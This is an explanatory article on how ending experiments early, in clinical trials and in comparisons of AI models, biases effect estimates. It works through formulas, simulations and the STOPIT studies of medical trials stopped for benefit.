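# Biased performance estimates from experiments and evaluations stopped early

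## What early stopping is and which estimates it touches

Early stopping means ending an experiment before collecting all the planned data, usually because of the early results. Medical researchers have done this under formal rules for decades, and people who test AI systems do it too, sometimes without a written rule. When a striking early result triggers the stop, that result tends to overstate the true effect.

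Suppose a team plans to compare two language models, A and B, on 200 test questions. It agrees beforehand to check the results after the first 100 and stop if the lead is large enough. At the check, B leads by 16 percentage points, which is large enough, so the team stops and reports that B beats A by 16 points. B's true lead is only 5 points, even though nobody cheated or mis-scored a question.

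The 5 points are the *true value*, the gap the two models would show over an endless supply of questions of the same kind. In practice nobody knows the true value, but the example assumes it. The 16 points are an *estimate*, computed from the questions the team happened to draw. A different hundred questions would have given a different estimate. The *standard error* measures how widely such estimates scatter through chance alone, and here it is 5 points after 100 questions. About two-thirds of such runs would show a gap within one standard error of the true value (between 0 and 10 points), and about 95% would show a gap within two (between −5 and 15). An estimate of 16 falls just outside the wider range, so it is unusual but not extremely rare.

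FDA's *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2019), the US drug regulator's guidance to industry, defines *bias* as a systematic tendency of the estimate to deviate from the true value. An unbiased method can still produce a single estimate that is far off, as long as its overestimates and underestimates cancel out over many runs.

The check after 100 questions is an *interim look*, an analysis made before the planned end at which the team may stop. The *stopping boundary* is the value the result must reach at that look, which in the example is 2.797 standard errors, or 14 points. The *stopping rule* is the whole condition, written down or not, that decides when data collection ends. A researcher who checks a dashboard every morning and ends the run once she likes the number also has a stopping rule, but nobody can reconstruct it afterwards. The reported 16 points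 are a *naive estimate* because the team computed them as if 100 questions had been the plan all along.

### Relative risk

The example reports a difference, but medical trials often report a ratio. The boundary of 2.797 comes from one such trial, MUSEC, which *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* (Robertson, Choodari-Oskooei and colleagues, 2022) uses as a worked case. The MUSEC investigators gave patients with multiple sclerosis either a cannabis extract or a placebo and recorded whether their muscle stiffness eased. The counts at the interim look were as follows.

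| Group | Patients | Relief | No relief | Risk of no relief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 97 | 12 | 85 | 85/97 = 0.88 |
| Cannabis extract | 101 | 27 | 74 | 74/101 = 0.73 |

The *relative risk* is the risk in the treated group divided by the risk in the control group, here about 0.84. The *relative risk reduction* is 1 minus the relative risk, about 16%. The ratio depends on which outcome one counts, and the same patients give a ratio of 2.16 if one divides the rates of relief instead. Trials usually count the bad outcome, so a helpful treatment has a relative risk below 1, and a trial that exaggerates the benefit reports a relative risk that is too low. If the true relative risk were 0.90 and the trial reported 0.80, the reported relative risk reduction would be 20%, double the true 10%.

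MUSEC did not stop at this look. Its result stood at 2.540 standard errors, just short of the boundary.

### False positives and inflated effects

Looking at data early can cause two separate problems, and fixing one does not necessarily fix the other.

The better-known problem is the *false positive*, finding a difference where none exists. Each look at the data is another opportunity for one to occur by chance. The textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* cites figures published by Armitage and colleagues in 1969, which show that a test with a nominal 5% false-positive rate has a true rate of 14.2% after five equally spaced looks and 37.4% after a hundred. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) describes the two-page note in which McPherson, one of Armitage's co-authors, explained the problem to doctors. Ten unadjusted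 looks raise the rate to nearly 20%, and a threshold of 1.07% at each look brings it back to 5%.

The general remedy is to require stronger evidence at each look, so that the chances of error add up to the intended total. The boundary in MUSEC follows a scheme by O'Brien and Fleming, which is very strict early on and relaxes towards the end. It requires 2.797 standard errors at the halfway look and 1.977 at the close, where a single test would require 1.96. If models A and B were equally good, a run with this boundary would stop at the first look about once in 390 attempts, and the two looks together would produce a false positive 2.5% of the time, the same rate as a single test at 1.96.

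The run can stop at the first look only if B leads by at least 14 points. B's true lead is 5 points, so every run that stops there overstates the lead by at least 9 points and reports at least 2.8 times the true value. The boundary was meant to keep the team from declaring B better when it isn't, and that error hasn't occurred here, because B is better.

A stricter boundary makes the overestimate worse for the runs that do stop. With the ordinary threshold of 1.96, the smallest lead that could end the run would be 9.8 points. Raising the threshold to 2.797 protects against false positives but lifts that minimum to 14 points. *Covariate Adjustment in Bayesian Adaptive Randomized Controlled Trials* (2022) cites an earlier comparison of three stopping rules, which also concluded that more stringent rules carry a greater risk of overestimation "if the rule is actually invoked". Strict rules are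 invoked less often. In the example, about one run in six would stop at the first look under the looser threshold, compared with about one in 28 under the stricter one.

The size of the bias therefore depends on which runs one averages over. The *unconditional bias* is the average error over all runs the design could produce, whether or not they stopped early. The *conditional bias* is the average error over only the runs that stopped at a given point. *Communicating results in trials with multiple hypotheses or adaptive design features* (2026) reports that the naive estimate's unconditional bias is typically small, but its conditional bias after a stop for benefit can be substantial. The paper also cites Freidlin and Korn's cautionary finding that this conditional bias is usually not much larger than the overestimation in comparable fixed-size trials with positive results, since selecting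 successful trials inflates their estimates even without an interim look.

The upward direction of the bias does not depend on the example's numbers. *On conditional versus marginal bias in multi-armed bandits* (2020), a paper on experiments that adapt as data arrive, shows that the average is biased upward in a test that ends on crossing an upper line. The bias remains positive when a fixed maximum length ends the runs that never cross.

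Regulators treat erroneous conclusions and unreliable estimates as separate problems. FDA lists a principle for each and notes that statisticians have studied estimation less. ICH, the council that harmonises drug rules across countries, also separates them in its draft *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), and asks sponsors to plan an adjusted estimate as well as a stopping boundary. Few published trials report such an adjustment. Robertson and colleagues cite a review of trials with planned interim looks in leading medical journals. Of the 46 that stopped early, only three disclosed any correction for bias.

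### Reasons for stopping

Only some early stops distort the estimate. If the run would have continued had the same number of observations come out differently, the stop has selected for a certain kind of result.

Stopping for a *favourable result* is the clearest case, and it biases the estimate upwards. Runs that continue past the interim look have a smaller downward bias, because they are the ones that lacked a lucky start. Robertson and colleagues describe a reanalysis of GUSTO, a large heart-attack trial, in which Marschner and Schou argue that this downward bias may have led the trial to understate the new therapy's effect and so made it look less cost-effective than it was.

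Stopping for an *unfavourable result* tends to have the opposite effect, making a treatment look worse than it is. Trialists call it stopping for futility when the interim data suggest that the trial is unlikely to show a benefit. If the treatment has a modest real effect but the early results are poor by chance, the trial will underestimate that effect. Catalog of Bias' *Early Stopping Bias* gives the example of GUIDE-IT, a trial of a blood marker for steering heart-failure treatment, which ended early because the two groups were faring alike. A later meta-analysis that included GUIDE-IT found a benefit, but this is weak evidence that the trial's estimate was too low, since the benefit disappeared when the reviewers kept only the studies at low risk of bias. Such underestimates do less visible damage because nobody promotes a treatment because of a futile trial, but they still matter to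 anyone who later pools the results. Stopping for harm is also stopping for an unfavourable result, and it can overstate the risk, especially when there have been few adverse events.

*Precision-based stopping* means ending a run once the uncertainty interval is narrow enough, regardless of the result. If the scatter of the data is known in advance, the width of the interval depends only on the number of observations, so the stop introduces no bias. It can bias pass rates, because their estimated scatter shrinks as the observed rate nears 0% or 100%. If a model answers its first 20 questions correctly, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, and a team that looked only at the width would stop there and record a perfect score. This bias pushes the estimate away from 50%, and requiring a sensible minimum number of questions removes most of it.

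An *exhausted budget* does not bias the estimate if the budget was set without regard to the results, the questions came in random order, and each question costs the same whether the model passes or fails. It only makes the estimate less precise than planned. But budgets are often negotiable. If a manager declines to pay for the second hundred questions after seeing a 16-point lead, but would have paid after a 3-point lead, the evaluation stopped because the result was favourable.

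The last category is stopping because of an outside event, such as a funder withdrawing, recruitment being too slow, or another group publishing an answer that makes the question less interesting. Bias is unlikely in these cases, according to Catalog of Bias. The interim result played no part in the decision to stop, so an estimate that was too low by chance was as likely to be recorded as one that was too high.

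### Other estimates from the same run

The FDA warns that stopping early also distorts estimates of any secondary outcome that is correlated with the primary one. In the model comparison, the team might also record how many questions each model answers correctly without a tool. If the chance variation that favoured B on the main score also favoured it on this one, the second gap is too large as well, even though the team didn't use that score to decide when to stop. Confidence intervals, which are supposed to contain the true value with a stated frequency, can contain it less often than that.

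Early stopping can bias cost estimates in the same way. Robertson and colleagues report simulations by Flight in which early stopping biased health-economic estimates that correlated strongly with the clinical outcome. A related review found no health-economic analysis that had adjusted for a design with interim looks.

### Why stop early at all

Despite these drawbacks, the case for early stopping is strong in medicine. PARADIGM-HF compared a new heart-failure drug with an established one, measuring death from cardiovascular causes or admission to hospital. The trial ended at its third interim look, when the results for the new drug crossed the stopping boundary. Continuing would have kept patients on the inferior drug in order to estimate the effect more precisely.

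Stopping early also saves time and money. FDA estimates that one look halfway through a trial, with an O'Brien–Fleming boundary, reduces the expected sample size by roughly 15% if the drug works as well as its developers assumed. *Sequential Analysis* gives the example of a two-group comparison that needs 172 participants with a single analysis at the end. Adding one interim look with a strict boundary keeps the maximum at 172 and lowers the average to about 149 when the effect is real. A more lenient boundary raises the maximum to 190 but lowers the average to about 132. Teams that evaluate AI models have no patients to protect, but they pay for computation and human graders and often have a release date to meet.

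Besides introducing bias, stopping a trial early reduces its chance of detecting side effects. Robertson and colleagues mention a trial of vitamin E in premature babies that ended at about half its planned size after showing fewer brain haemorrhages. A later synthesis of the evidence found that vitamin E raises the risk of sepsis, which the trial had not detected.

A team can therefore be right to stop early but wrong in what it reports. If the two models cost the same and the team in the example only needs to choose one, it loses nothing by stopping at 100 questions, because it picks B and B is better. If B costs twice as much to run, the team needs to know whether B is better by 16 points or by 5.

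## Why a result that triggers a stop is too large on average

After 100 questions, the observed gap between models B and A is the sum of B's true lead and random error. The true lead is 5 points in every run, so the runs that reach the 14-point boundary are those in which random error added most to the gap. *Stopping randomized trials early for benefit*, the protocol for a study of medical trials that ended this way, describes them as stopping at a "random high" and predicts that later trials of the same treatment will find a smaller effect. If the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), a short calculation gives the average amount by which the stopped runs overstate B's lead.

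### One look at the halfway point

The calculation needs six quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| θ | true effect | 5 points |
| s | standard error at the first look | 5 points |
| c | stopping boundary, in standard errors | 2.797 |
| a | luck needed to stop, in standard errors: c − θ/s | 1.797 |
| φ(a) | height of the standard bell curve at a | 0.0794 |
| Φ(a) | share of the curve's area to the left of a | 0.9638 |

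The standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, describes luck measured in standard errors. B's true lead is one standard error, so luck must add at least another 1.797 for a run to reach the boundary. The chance of that is the area under the curve to the right of a = 1.797, which is 1 − Φ(a), or 3.6%.

To find the average luck of the runs that stop, add up every value of luck above a, weighted by how often it occurs, and divide by the share of runs that stop. The weighted sum is the integral of xφ(x) from a upwards. The slope of the bell curve at any point x is −xφ(x), so the integral is simply φ(a). Multiplying by s turns luck back into points:

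mean estimate among early stops = θ + s × φ(a) / (1 − Φ(a))

In the example, the fraction is 0.0794/0.0362, or 2.19. Multiplying it by five gives 11.0 points, so the average result among runs that stop early is 16.0 points.

The runs that continue have slightly bad luck in their first hundred questions. Luck averages zero over all runs, so theirs must average −φ(a)/Φ(a) to balance the good luck of the runs that stopped. Their second hundred questions bring fresh luck, which averages zero, and the final estimate is the mean of the two halves. The second half therefore dilutes the deficit by a factor of two:

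mean estimate among runs that continue = θ − (s/2) × φ(a) / Φ(a)

This comes to 4.8 points. To get the unconditional bias, weight each group's error by its share of the runs. The early stops contribute +s × φ(a) and the others −(s/2) × φ(a), which leaves

unconditional bias = s × φ(a) / 2

or 0.2 points. All runs together average 5.2. Robertson and colleagues give a more general formula, due to Emerson, which reduces to this one when the look comes exactly halfway.

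If a team runs this design many times and averages all the results it reports, the average will be off by 0.2 points. But a run that stops early will be off by 11 points on average, and by at least 9 because of the 14-point minimum. The smaller figure is useful for choosing between designs, but someone reading a report of a stopped run already knows that it stopped, so the relevant figure is the conditional bias of 11 points. The reader can't correct the result by subtracting 11 points, because calculating the bias requires the true lead, which the run was supposed to find out. Later sections cover estimators that try to get around this problem.

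### Strict and lenient boundaries

With the ordinary threshold of 1.96, the luck needed to stop falls to 0.96 standard errors and the picture changes as follows.

| | Boundary 2.797 | Boundary 1.96 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest lead that stops the run | 14.0 points | 9.8 points |
| Share of runs that stop early | 3.6% | 16.9% |
| Mean estimate among early stops | 16.0 points | 12.5 points |
| Mean estimate among runs that continue | 4.8 points | 4.2 points |
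| Mean estimate over all runs | 5.2 points | 5.6 points |

Raising the boundary makes early stops both rarer and more exaggerated because it removes the runs that would have stopped with leads of 10 to 14 points, which were the least exaggerated. The remaining early stops needed more luck. Their leads average only 2 points above the boundary because, far out on the bell curve, a slightly larger amount of luck is much rarer.

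The strict boundary produces less bias over all runs, because its excess of 11 points affects one run in 28, while the lenient boundary's excess of 7.5 points affects one in six. The unconditional bias under the lenient boundary is 0.6 points, about three times that under the strict one. The strict boundary is therefore preferable when the rules are judged by their average error. For a reader who has only the report of a single stopped run, the lenient boundary is preferable because the excess in stopped runs is smaller.

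### How the bias varies with the true effect

Hughes and Pocock (1988), in *Stopping rules and estimation problems in clinical trials*, simulated a typical trial in patients who had survived a heart attack and estimated the ratio of the two groups' risks. They did this under several schemes of planned looks at the data, and under naive monitoring, in which the investigators check continually and stop as soon as the result is statistically significant. With planned looks, the median bias was small, and it was greatest for effects that the trial had a reasonable chance of detecting. The bias was larger in trials that stopped early, and "dramatic" under naive monitoring. Pocock and Hughes (1989) also discussed the subject in a paper on the practical problems of interim analyses.

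Using the median to measure bias makes the overall problem look milder. *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs I* (Robertson, Choodari-Oskooei and colleagues, 2021) defines an estimate as *median-unbiased* if it is as likely to be too high as too low. In the running example, the naive estimate is too high in 50.1% of runs, so it is almost median-unbiased, although its mean is off by 0.2 points. A few very large results shift a mean much more than a median.

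Hughes and Pocock also noticed that planned looks give the distribution of estimates several peaks. In the running example, the estimates form a small cluster just above 14 points and a large one around 4.8, with very few in between. A reader who combines studies in a meta-analysis normally assumes a single bell curve around the truth, which is wrong here.

In *Randomised trials with provision for early stopping for benefit (or harm)*, Walter, Guyatt and colleagues (2019) derived exact formulas for the overestimate in stopped trials, the underestimate in completed ones and the overall bias. The same quantities are shown below for the running example, with the boundary fixed at 2.797 and B's true lead varying.

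| True lead | Runs that stop early | Mean among early stops | Mean among the rest | Mean over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 3.6% | 16.0 | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 21% | 16.8 | 9.1 | 10.7 |
| 15 | 58% | 18.4 | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| 20 | 89% | 21.1 | 15.8 | 20.5 |

The third column shows that the average lead in runs that stop early is about 16 points whether B is no better than A, 5 points better or 10 points better. This average depends far more on the boundary than on the models, so a stopped run is good evidence that B is ahead but poor evidence of how far. The average comes close to the true lead only when the true lead exceeds the boundary, so that most runs stop anyway.

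The fourth column shows a growing error in the opposite direction. When B really leads by 20 points, a run that fails to stop must have had a bad start, and its final estimate is about 4 points too low. Only about one in nine runs fails to stop.

In the last column the bias is never more than 1 point. It is largest, at about one-fifth of the first-look standard error, when the true lead equals the boundary and half the runs stop. In the two-look formula the boundary c enters only through a, so a stricter rule moves the peak to a larger true effect without changing its height. Walter and colleagues also concluded that the maximum overall bias is the same for every stopping rule. They found that the overall bias is usually below 10% of the true benefit, and that the greatest concern is with studies that do stop, especially when stopping was unlikely.

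### Sample size and timing

Robertson and colleagues reproduce part of these calculations for trials with 620, 100 and 40 participants. Each trial has one interim look, halfway through, with a one-sided O'Brien–Fleming boundary, and an outcome whose standard deviation is 1. These sizes give an 80% chance of detecting true effects of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 respectively. The true effect varies from −0.5 to 1 across the calculations.

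Smaller trials that stop early overestimate the effect more, because their standard errors are larger and so they need a larger observed effect to reach the boundary. By the formula above, a trial of 620 people in their set-up can stop only if the observed effect is at least 0.27, while a trial of 40 needs at least 1.06. If the true effect is 0.2, the average estimate from 40-person trials that stop early will be about 1.2, six times the true effect. Less than 3% of 40-person trials will stop early, and Robertson and colleagues stress that one has to consider the size of the bias together with the chance of stopping. But the rare trial that does stop may still lead doctors to adopt the treatment, and readers are unlikely to hear much about the others.

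Trials that run to completion underestimate the effect on average, but by less than stopped trials overestimate it. The underestimate grows with the size of the trial and with the true effect. A large trial of an effective treatment will usually stop early, so if one doesn't, its results were probably low by chance.

Even a trial designed for the right effect overestimates it, on average, when it stops early. When the true effect is exactly the one each trial was built to detect, the formula implies that just over a quarter of trials stop at the halfway look, and those report an effect about two-thirds too large. This holds for all three sizes.

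*Stopping clinical trials early for benefit*, a simulation study of O'Brien–Fleming boundaries and another strict scheme, reached a much milder conclusion. It found considerable inflation only at very early looks, and a negligible impact from stopping at half the planned information or later, provided that the trial has adequate power and the looks are planned in advance. Part of the disagreement arises because the study measured inflation against positive fixed-size trials, which are inflated themselves. In the running example, runs of 200 questions with no interim look would average 9.2 points if only those that reached 1.96 standard errors were kept. Some of the gap between 5 and 16 points therefore comes from keeping only positive results, which inflates the average even when nobody looks early.

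That explains only part of the inflation. If B's true lead were 10 points, the comparison would have adequate power, since 200 questions would detect the lead about four times in five. Positive full-length runs would average 11.2 points, and runs stopped early would average 16.8. The extra inflation is modest when averaged over all positive runs, early or late, but hard to call negligible for someone who has only the stopped run.

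Runs that stop at earlier looks overstate the lead by more on average. If the team checked after 50 questions, the standard error would be 7.1 points, and a boundary of 2.797 would require a lead of nearly 20 points. Under 2% of runs would reach it, and they would report an average lead of 22 points. An O'Brien–Fleming scheme, which is stricter at early looks, would require a lead of about 28 points after 50 questions. Fewer than one run in a thousand would reach that, but its estimate would be far too large. Robertson and colleagues point out that in trials that count events such as deaths, how early a look is depends on the number of events so far, so a trial with thousands of patients and a dozen deaths is still at an early stage.

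The unconditional bias also depends on the size of the first batch. *On the sample mean after a group sequential trial* (Berckmoes, Ivanova and Molenberghs, 2017) proves that, for a fixed number of looks, the bias shrinks at least as fast as 1 divided by the square root of the first batch's size. Making every stage four times as large therefore halves the worst case. For this reason, they recommend a fairly large first batch. This exposes more patients before anyone checks the results, but they argue that planners should care about the expected length of a trial, and that a very short minimum shortens the trial little on average if it almost never ends there.

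### A general formula for the bias

The calculations so far assume bell-shaped errors and a single look. A more general result holds without either assumption, and it also explains why some kinds of stopping bias the estimate downwards or not at all.

Over many runs, B's average total equals its true lead multiplied by the average number of questions, even if the team chose when to stop by watching the results. This is Abraham Wald's equation, and it holds because the team decides whether to ask each question before seeing the answer. Each question asked therefore adds the true lead to B's running total on average, whatever has happened so far.

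A thousand runs of the example show how this can hold while the reported averages are wrong. About 36 runs stop after 100 questions with a mean lead of 16 points, and the other 964 go on to 200 questions with a mean lead of 4.8. The lead across all 196,400 questions is 5.0 points, but the average of the thousand reported leads is 5.2. That average is higher because the short runs exaggerate the lead, and counting every run equally gives each of their questions twice the weight of a question in a long run.

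To turn this into a formula, let N be the number of questions in a run, E mean "the average over all runs", and Cov stand for *covariance*, which is positive if two quantities tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. Wald's equation states that E(N × estimate) = θ × E(N). The covariance of the estimate and N is, by definition, E(N × estimate) − E(N) × E(estimate). Substituting the first into the second and dividing by E(N) gives

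bias = −Cov(estimate, N) / E(N)

In the example, the covariance is about −39 and the average length is 196.4 questions, which gives the same bias of 0.2 points as before. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo proved this version in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019), extending a formula that Bowden and Trippa had derived for experiments of fixed total length. Their version describes only the unconditional bias.

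The pooled figure matters when combining studies, because a meta-analysis usually gives larger studies more weight, roughly as counting by question does. Walter and colleagues show that the combined estimate can be essentially unbiased even if some of the studies had stopping rules. Leaving out the stopped runs would be a mistake, because the remaining 964 average only 4.8 points. Robertson and colleagues report that Schou and co-authors found the same in clinical trials, with substantial bias when they removed the trials that had stopped early and little when they kept them.

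### Which way the bias points

When a good result ends the run, high estimates go with short runs, so the covariance between the estimate and the run length is negative and the bias is positive. Shin and colleagues show that the estimate cannot be too low on average if raising any single observation, with all the others unchanged, could never delay the stop. The observations need only have a finite mean, and the stopping rule need not use the average of the data. The formulas of Berckmoes and colleagues also cover rules with no sharp threshold, under which a better result only makes a stop more likely. This is probably closer to how a manager reading a dashboard behaves.

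Early stopping also biases each model's own score. Shin and colleagues simulated a test that alternated draws from two sources and stopped once the first was far enough ahead, or after 200 total draws. Over 10,000 repetitions, the first source's average was too high and the second's too low, both when the sources were equal and when the first was better. In the running example, if the two models' scores are equally noisy, the 11-point excess splits evenly, so an early stop overstates B's accuracy by about 5.5 points and understates A's by the same amount. B's accuracy is still overstated if a team later reports it without the comparison.

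Continuous checking without a maximum length behaves differently from a single look. Shin and colleagues cite Siegmund's result for a process that the experimenter watches continuously and stops when it crosses a line. If each observation has a standard deviation of 1 and the line's slope is no greater than that of the true trend, the bias is exactly 1 divided by the line's starting height. If the team checked after every question and stopped once B had 14 more correct answers than A, however long that took, the bias would be about 1.8 points. Requiring 28 more correct answers would halve it to 0.9. Here a stricter boundary reduces the bias even among runs that stop, because every run eventually stops and the stricter rule makes them all longer.

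Stopping for futility reverses the sign of the bias. If a poor result ends the run, low estimates tend to come from short runs, so the covariance is positive and the bias is negative. Suppose the team gave up after 100 questions whenever B was not ahead. About 16% of runs would stop, and their average estimate would put B 2.6 points behind when it is really 5 points ahead. The remaining runs would average 5.7 points, slightly too high because runs with a bad start are excluded, and all runs together would average 4.4. Walter, Han and colleagues (2017) found the same pattern in trials with futility rules. The overall bias was often small because stopping was unlikely in many practical situations, but the trials that did stop could substantially underestimate the effect.

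A rule can stop a run for either a high or a low result. The overestimates and underestimates may then cancel on average, but the error in each run remains. For example, if A and B were equally good and the team stopped whenever either led by 14 points, the unconditional bias would be zero, but every run that stopped early would be wrong by at least 14 points.

If the sample size is independent of the results, the covariance is zero and so is the bias. A team that tossed a coin after each batch to decide whether to continue would have runs of very different lengths but an unbiased average. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guidance on reporting randomised trials, likewise considers bias from stopping unlikely when a trial ends on reaching its planned sample size, number of events, length of follow-up or closing date. For trials that end sooner, it asks authors to disclose why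 the trial stopped, who made the decision, and what part the funder played. Without those details, a reader can't tell whether the trial's length depended on its results.

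## How much clinical trials stopped for benefit overstate it

Most reports of trials stopped for benefit leave out details about the early stop. Montori, Devereaux and colleagues (2005), in *Randomized Trials Stopped Early for Benefit*, searched the medical literature up to November 2004 and found 143 trials that ended early because their interim results favoured the treatment. Of these, 28 didn't report the planned sample size, 45 didn't identify the interim analysis that led to the stop, and 48 either had no statistical stopping rule or didn't describe one. Only 14 adjusted their results for early stopping, and five of those adjusted the estimated effect. Of the 143 trials, 92 appeared in five leading medical journals, so many doctors will have read them.

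On average, the trials had enrolled 63% of the planned patients. The median trial stopped after 13 months of follow-up, one interim look and 66 *events*, which are the deaths, heart attacks or other outcomes that a trial counts. The median relative risk was 0.53, a 47% reduction in risk that few treatments achieve. Montori and colleagues compare this with beta-blockers, a standard type of heart drug, which achieved relative risks of 0.65 to 0.85 in trials with tens of thousands of patients.

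Trials with few events had the largest effects, and no trial with more than 195 events had a relative risk below 0.50. One of the smallest trials compared long and short courses of the blood thinner warfarin after hip replacement. The investigators stopped it at about a third of the planned sample, when 1 of 184 patients on the long course and 9 of 176 on the short course had developed clots. The relative risk was 0.11, but one more clot in the long-course group would have doubled it.

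We can't tell from a median of 0.53 how much of the benefit was luck. Treatments that really halve the risk are the most likely to end a trial early, so some of these results may be about right. Measuring the exaggeration requires a second estimate of each treatment's effect.

### Stopped trials against other trials of the same treatment

*Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) describes how the same research group got its second estimates from other trials. This study is usually called STOPIT-2, and the 2005 survey STOPIT-1. The group began with 195 truncated trials and looked for systematic reviews of the same medical questions. They extracted 2,488 trials from those reviews, and specialists who couldn't see the results judged which were similar enough to compare. This left 91 truncated trials and 424 others,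 covering 63 questions.

For each question, they divided the relative risk in the truncated trials by the pooled relative risk in the others. A *ratio of relative risks* of 1 means the two are equal, and a ratio below 1 means the truncated trials showed a larger benefit. The average ratio was 0.71 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.77). The ratio was 1 or less for 55 of the 63 questions.

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 untreated patients have a heart attack, and that the relative risk with treatment is 0.80 in the other trials. Treatment then prevents 20 heart attacks per 1,000 patients. At the average ratio of 0.71, a truncated trial would show a relative risk of 0.80 × 0.71 = 0.57, or 43 heart attacks prevented per 1,000 patients. A doctor relying on the truncated trial would expect to prevent one heart attack for every 23 patients treated, when the other trials imply one for every 50.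 If the other trials found no effect, the truncated trial would still show a 29% reduction in risk on average.

On 39 of the 63 questions, the other trials, when pooled, showed no statistically significant benefit. Some of those treatments may still work, because some of the pools were too small to detect a benefit. On one of the 39 questions, the only other trial had 15 patients.

The gap between truncated trials and the others narrowed as the number of events grew. Bassler and colleagues published a ratio for each of three size groups, but these ratios exaggerate the trend. They appear to average only the questions with ratios in a chosen band: below 0.5 for the smallest trials, 0.5 to 0.75 for the middle group and 0.75 to 1 for the largest. In the smallest group, 27 of the 46 questions had a ratio above 0.5, so the published average of 0.37 seems implausible for the whole group. The last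 column below pools every question in each group, using the paper's results for each question.

| Events in the truncated trials | Questions | Published ratio | Approximate ratio, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 200 | 46 | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| 200 to 500 | 12 | 0.65 | 0.8 |
| Over 500 | 5 | 0.88 | 0.9 |

The paper's regression also implies that the ratio rises more slowly with the number of events than the published ratios suggest. From the average of 0.71, 500 more events would raise the ratio to 0.78, and about 1,700 more would raise it to 1. Small truncated trials are still the least reliable, but applying the ratio of 0.37 to all of them would over-correct for their exaggeration.

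A formal stopping rule made little difference to the overstatement. About three-quarters of the truncated trials had one, and their ratios were somewhat closer to 1. But these trials also tended to have more events, and once Bassler and colleagues accounted for this, the remaining difference was small enough to be due to chance. That fits the calculations in the previous section, where a stricter boundary made early stops rarer but didn't make the estimates from stopped runs more accurate.

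Poor matching between the trials is unlikely to explain the gap. Where the questions matched most closely, the ratio was 0.64, further from 1 than the average. The ratio was also similar whether the truncated trials came early or late in the sequence of studies, so the gap doesn't seem to come from the first trials enrolling patients who responded better.

### A million simulated trials

STOPIT-2 could only compare one set of estimates with another, but in a simulation the error can be measured directly because the programmer sets the true effect. *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early* (Garrison et al., 2022) simulated a million trials, modeled on a real trial of low-dose warfarin against placebo that followed about 500 patients for about two years. Each simulated trial had one interim look and stopped if the result reached 2.782 standard errors, almost the same boundary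 as in the running example.

The researchers also had to make an assumption about how well new treatments usually work. Four doctors and four pharmacists who review drugs professionally agreed on a set of proportions. The researchers then repeated the simulation with more optimistic and more pessimistic proportions.

| | Main version | Optimistic | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs that cut risk by about 60% | 1% | 2% | 0.5% |
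| Drugs that cut risk by about 35% | 5% | 8% | 2.5% |
| Drugs that cut risk by about 15% | 39% | 50% | 29% |
| Drugs with no effect | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| Drugs that raise risk by about 20% | 5% | 0% | 8% |
| **Median overstatement in stopped trials** | 14.9 points | 15.2 points | 23.9 points |
| **Median ratio of observed to true reduction** | 1.37 | 1.31 | 1.64 |

The overstatement is measured in percentage points of relative risk reduction. In the study's main version, 4.7% of the trials stopped early, and they reported a median reduction of 55%, not far from the 47% in the real trials of the 2005 survey. The study puts the true reduction at roughly two-thirds of the observed one, although the median ratio of observed to true reduction, 1.37, implies closer to three-quarters. Fewer than 1% of the trials stopped for benefit involved a drug that was actually harmful.

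Replacing the main assumptions with the optimistic ones hardly changed the result, but using the pessimistic ones raised the overstatement by 9 points. This is because a stopped trial may have tested either a strong treatment or a weak one that looked strong by chance. The fewer strong treatments there are, the larger the share of stopped trials that tested weak ones.

The running example shows the same thing if B's true lead varies from one comparison to the next. Suppose that in one laboratory half of all new models are no better than the old ones, 40% are better by 5 points and 10% are better by 15 points. With the 14-point boundary, the average reported lead in its stopped runs would be 17.9 points, and the average true lead would be 12.8. In a second laboratory, 60% of new models are no better, 39% are better by 5 points and 1% are better by 15 points. The average reported lead in its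 stopped runs would be similar, at 16.6 points, but the average true lead would be only 7.3. The second laboratory's reports would therefore exaggerate the lead by 9.3 points on average, compared with 5.1 for the first.

For a treatment with a fixed true effect, raising the stopping boundary makes the stopped trials overstate the benefit more. Across many treatments, a higher boundary also screens out more of the weak ones, which roughly offsets the added overstatement. In the simulation, the overstatement stayed at about 15 points for boundaries between 2 and 3 standard errors and fell to 11 points at 4.

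The researchers also ran the same small trials to completion with no interim look and kept only those that showed a statistically significant benefit. These overstated the reduction by a median of 5.3 points, so selecting positive results would account for about a third of the 14.9 points even without early stopping. Large trials overstated the benefit much less, even when they stopped early. In simulations based on SPRINT, a blood-pressure trial with more than 9,000 patients, the median overstatement was 2.3 points.

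In all three kinds of trial, the overstatement depended mainly on the number of events. Keeping it below 5 points took about 250 events, more than three times as many as the typical small trial had when it stopped. Garrison's study recommends this minimum only for trials of common treatments to prevent heart disease and strokes, and notes that a "long-shot" treatment would need more events. The 5-point limit applies to the average trial, so an individual trial with 250 events can be further off.

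### The dispute over the comparison

The journal printed four letters criticizing STOPIT-2, together with a reply, under the title *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit* (2010). Some of the critics had helped develop the statistical methods for stopping trials early. Thomas Fleming, for example, co-developed the O'Brien–Fleming boundary.

The critics' main objection was that STOPIT-2 had sorted trials by their results and then found that the results differed. Scott Berry, Carlin and Connor compared this to running a trial, moving the patients who did well into the treatment group and the others into the control group, and concluding that the treatment works. Goodman, Donald Berry and Wittes argued that bias is a property of a procedure, so a subset of its results can't meaningfully be called biased. Stopped trials will show larger effects than the rest even if the procedure as a whole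 is almost unbiased. Scott Berry later repeated the criticism on a podcast with Viele, where they called it an error to calculate bias from early-stopped trials alone.

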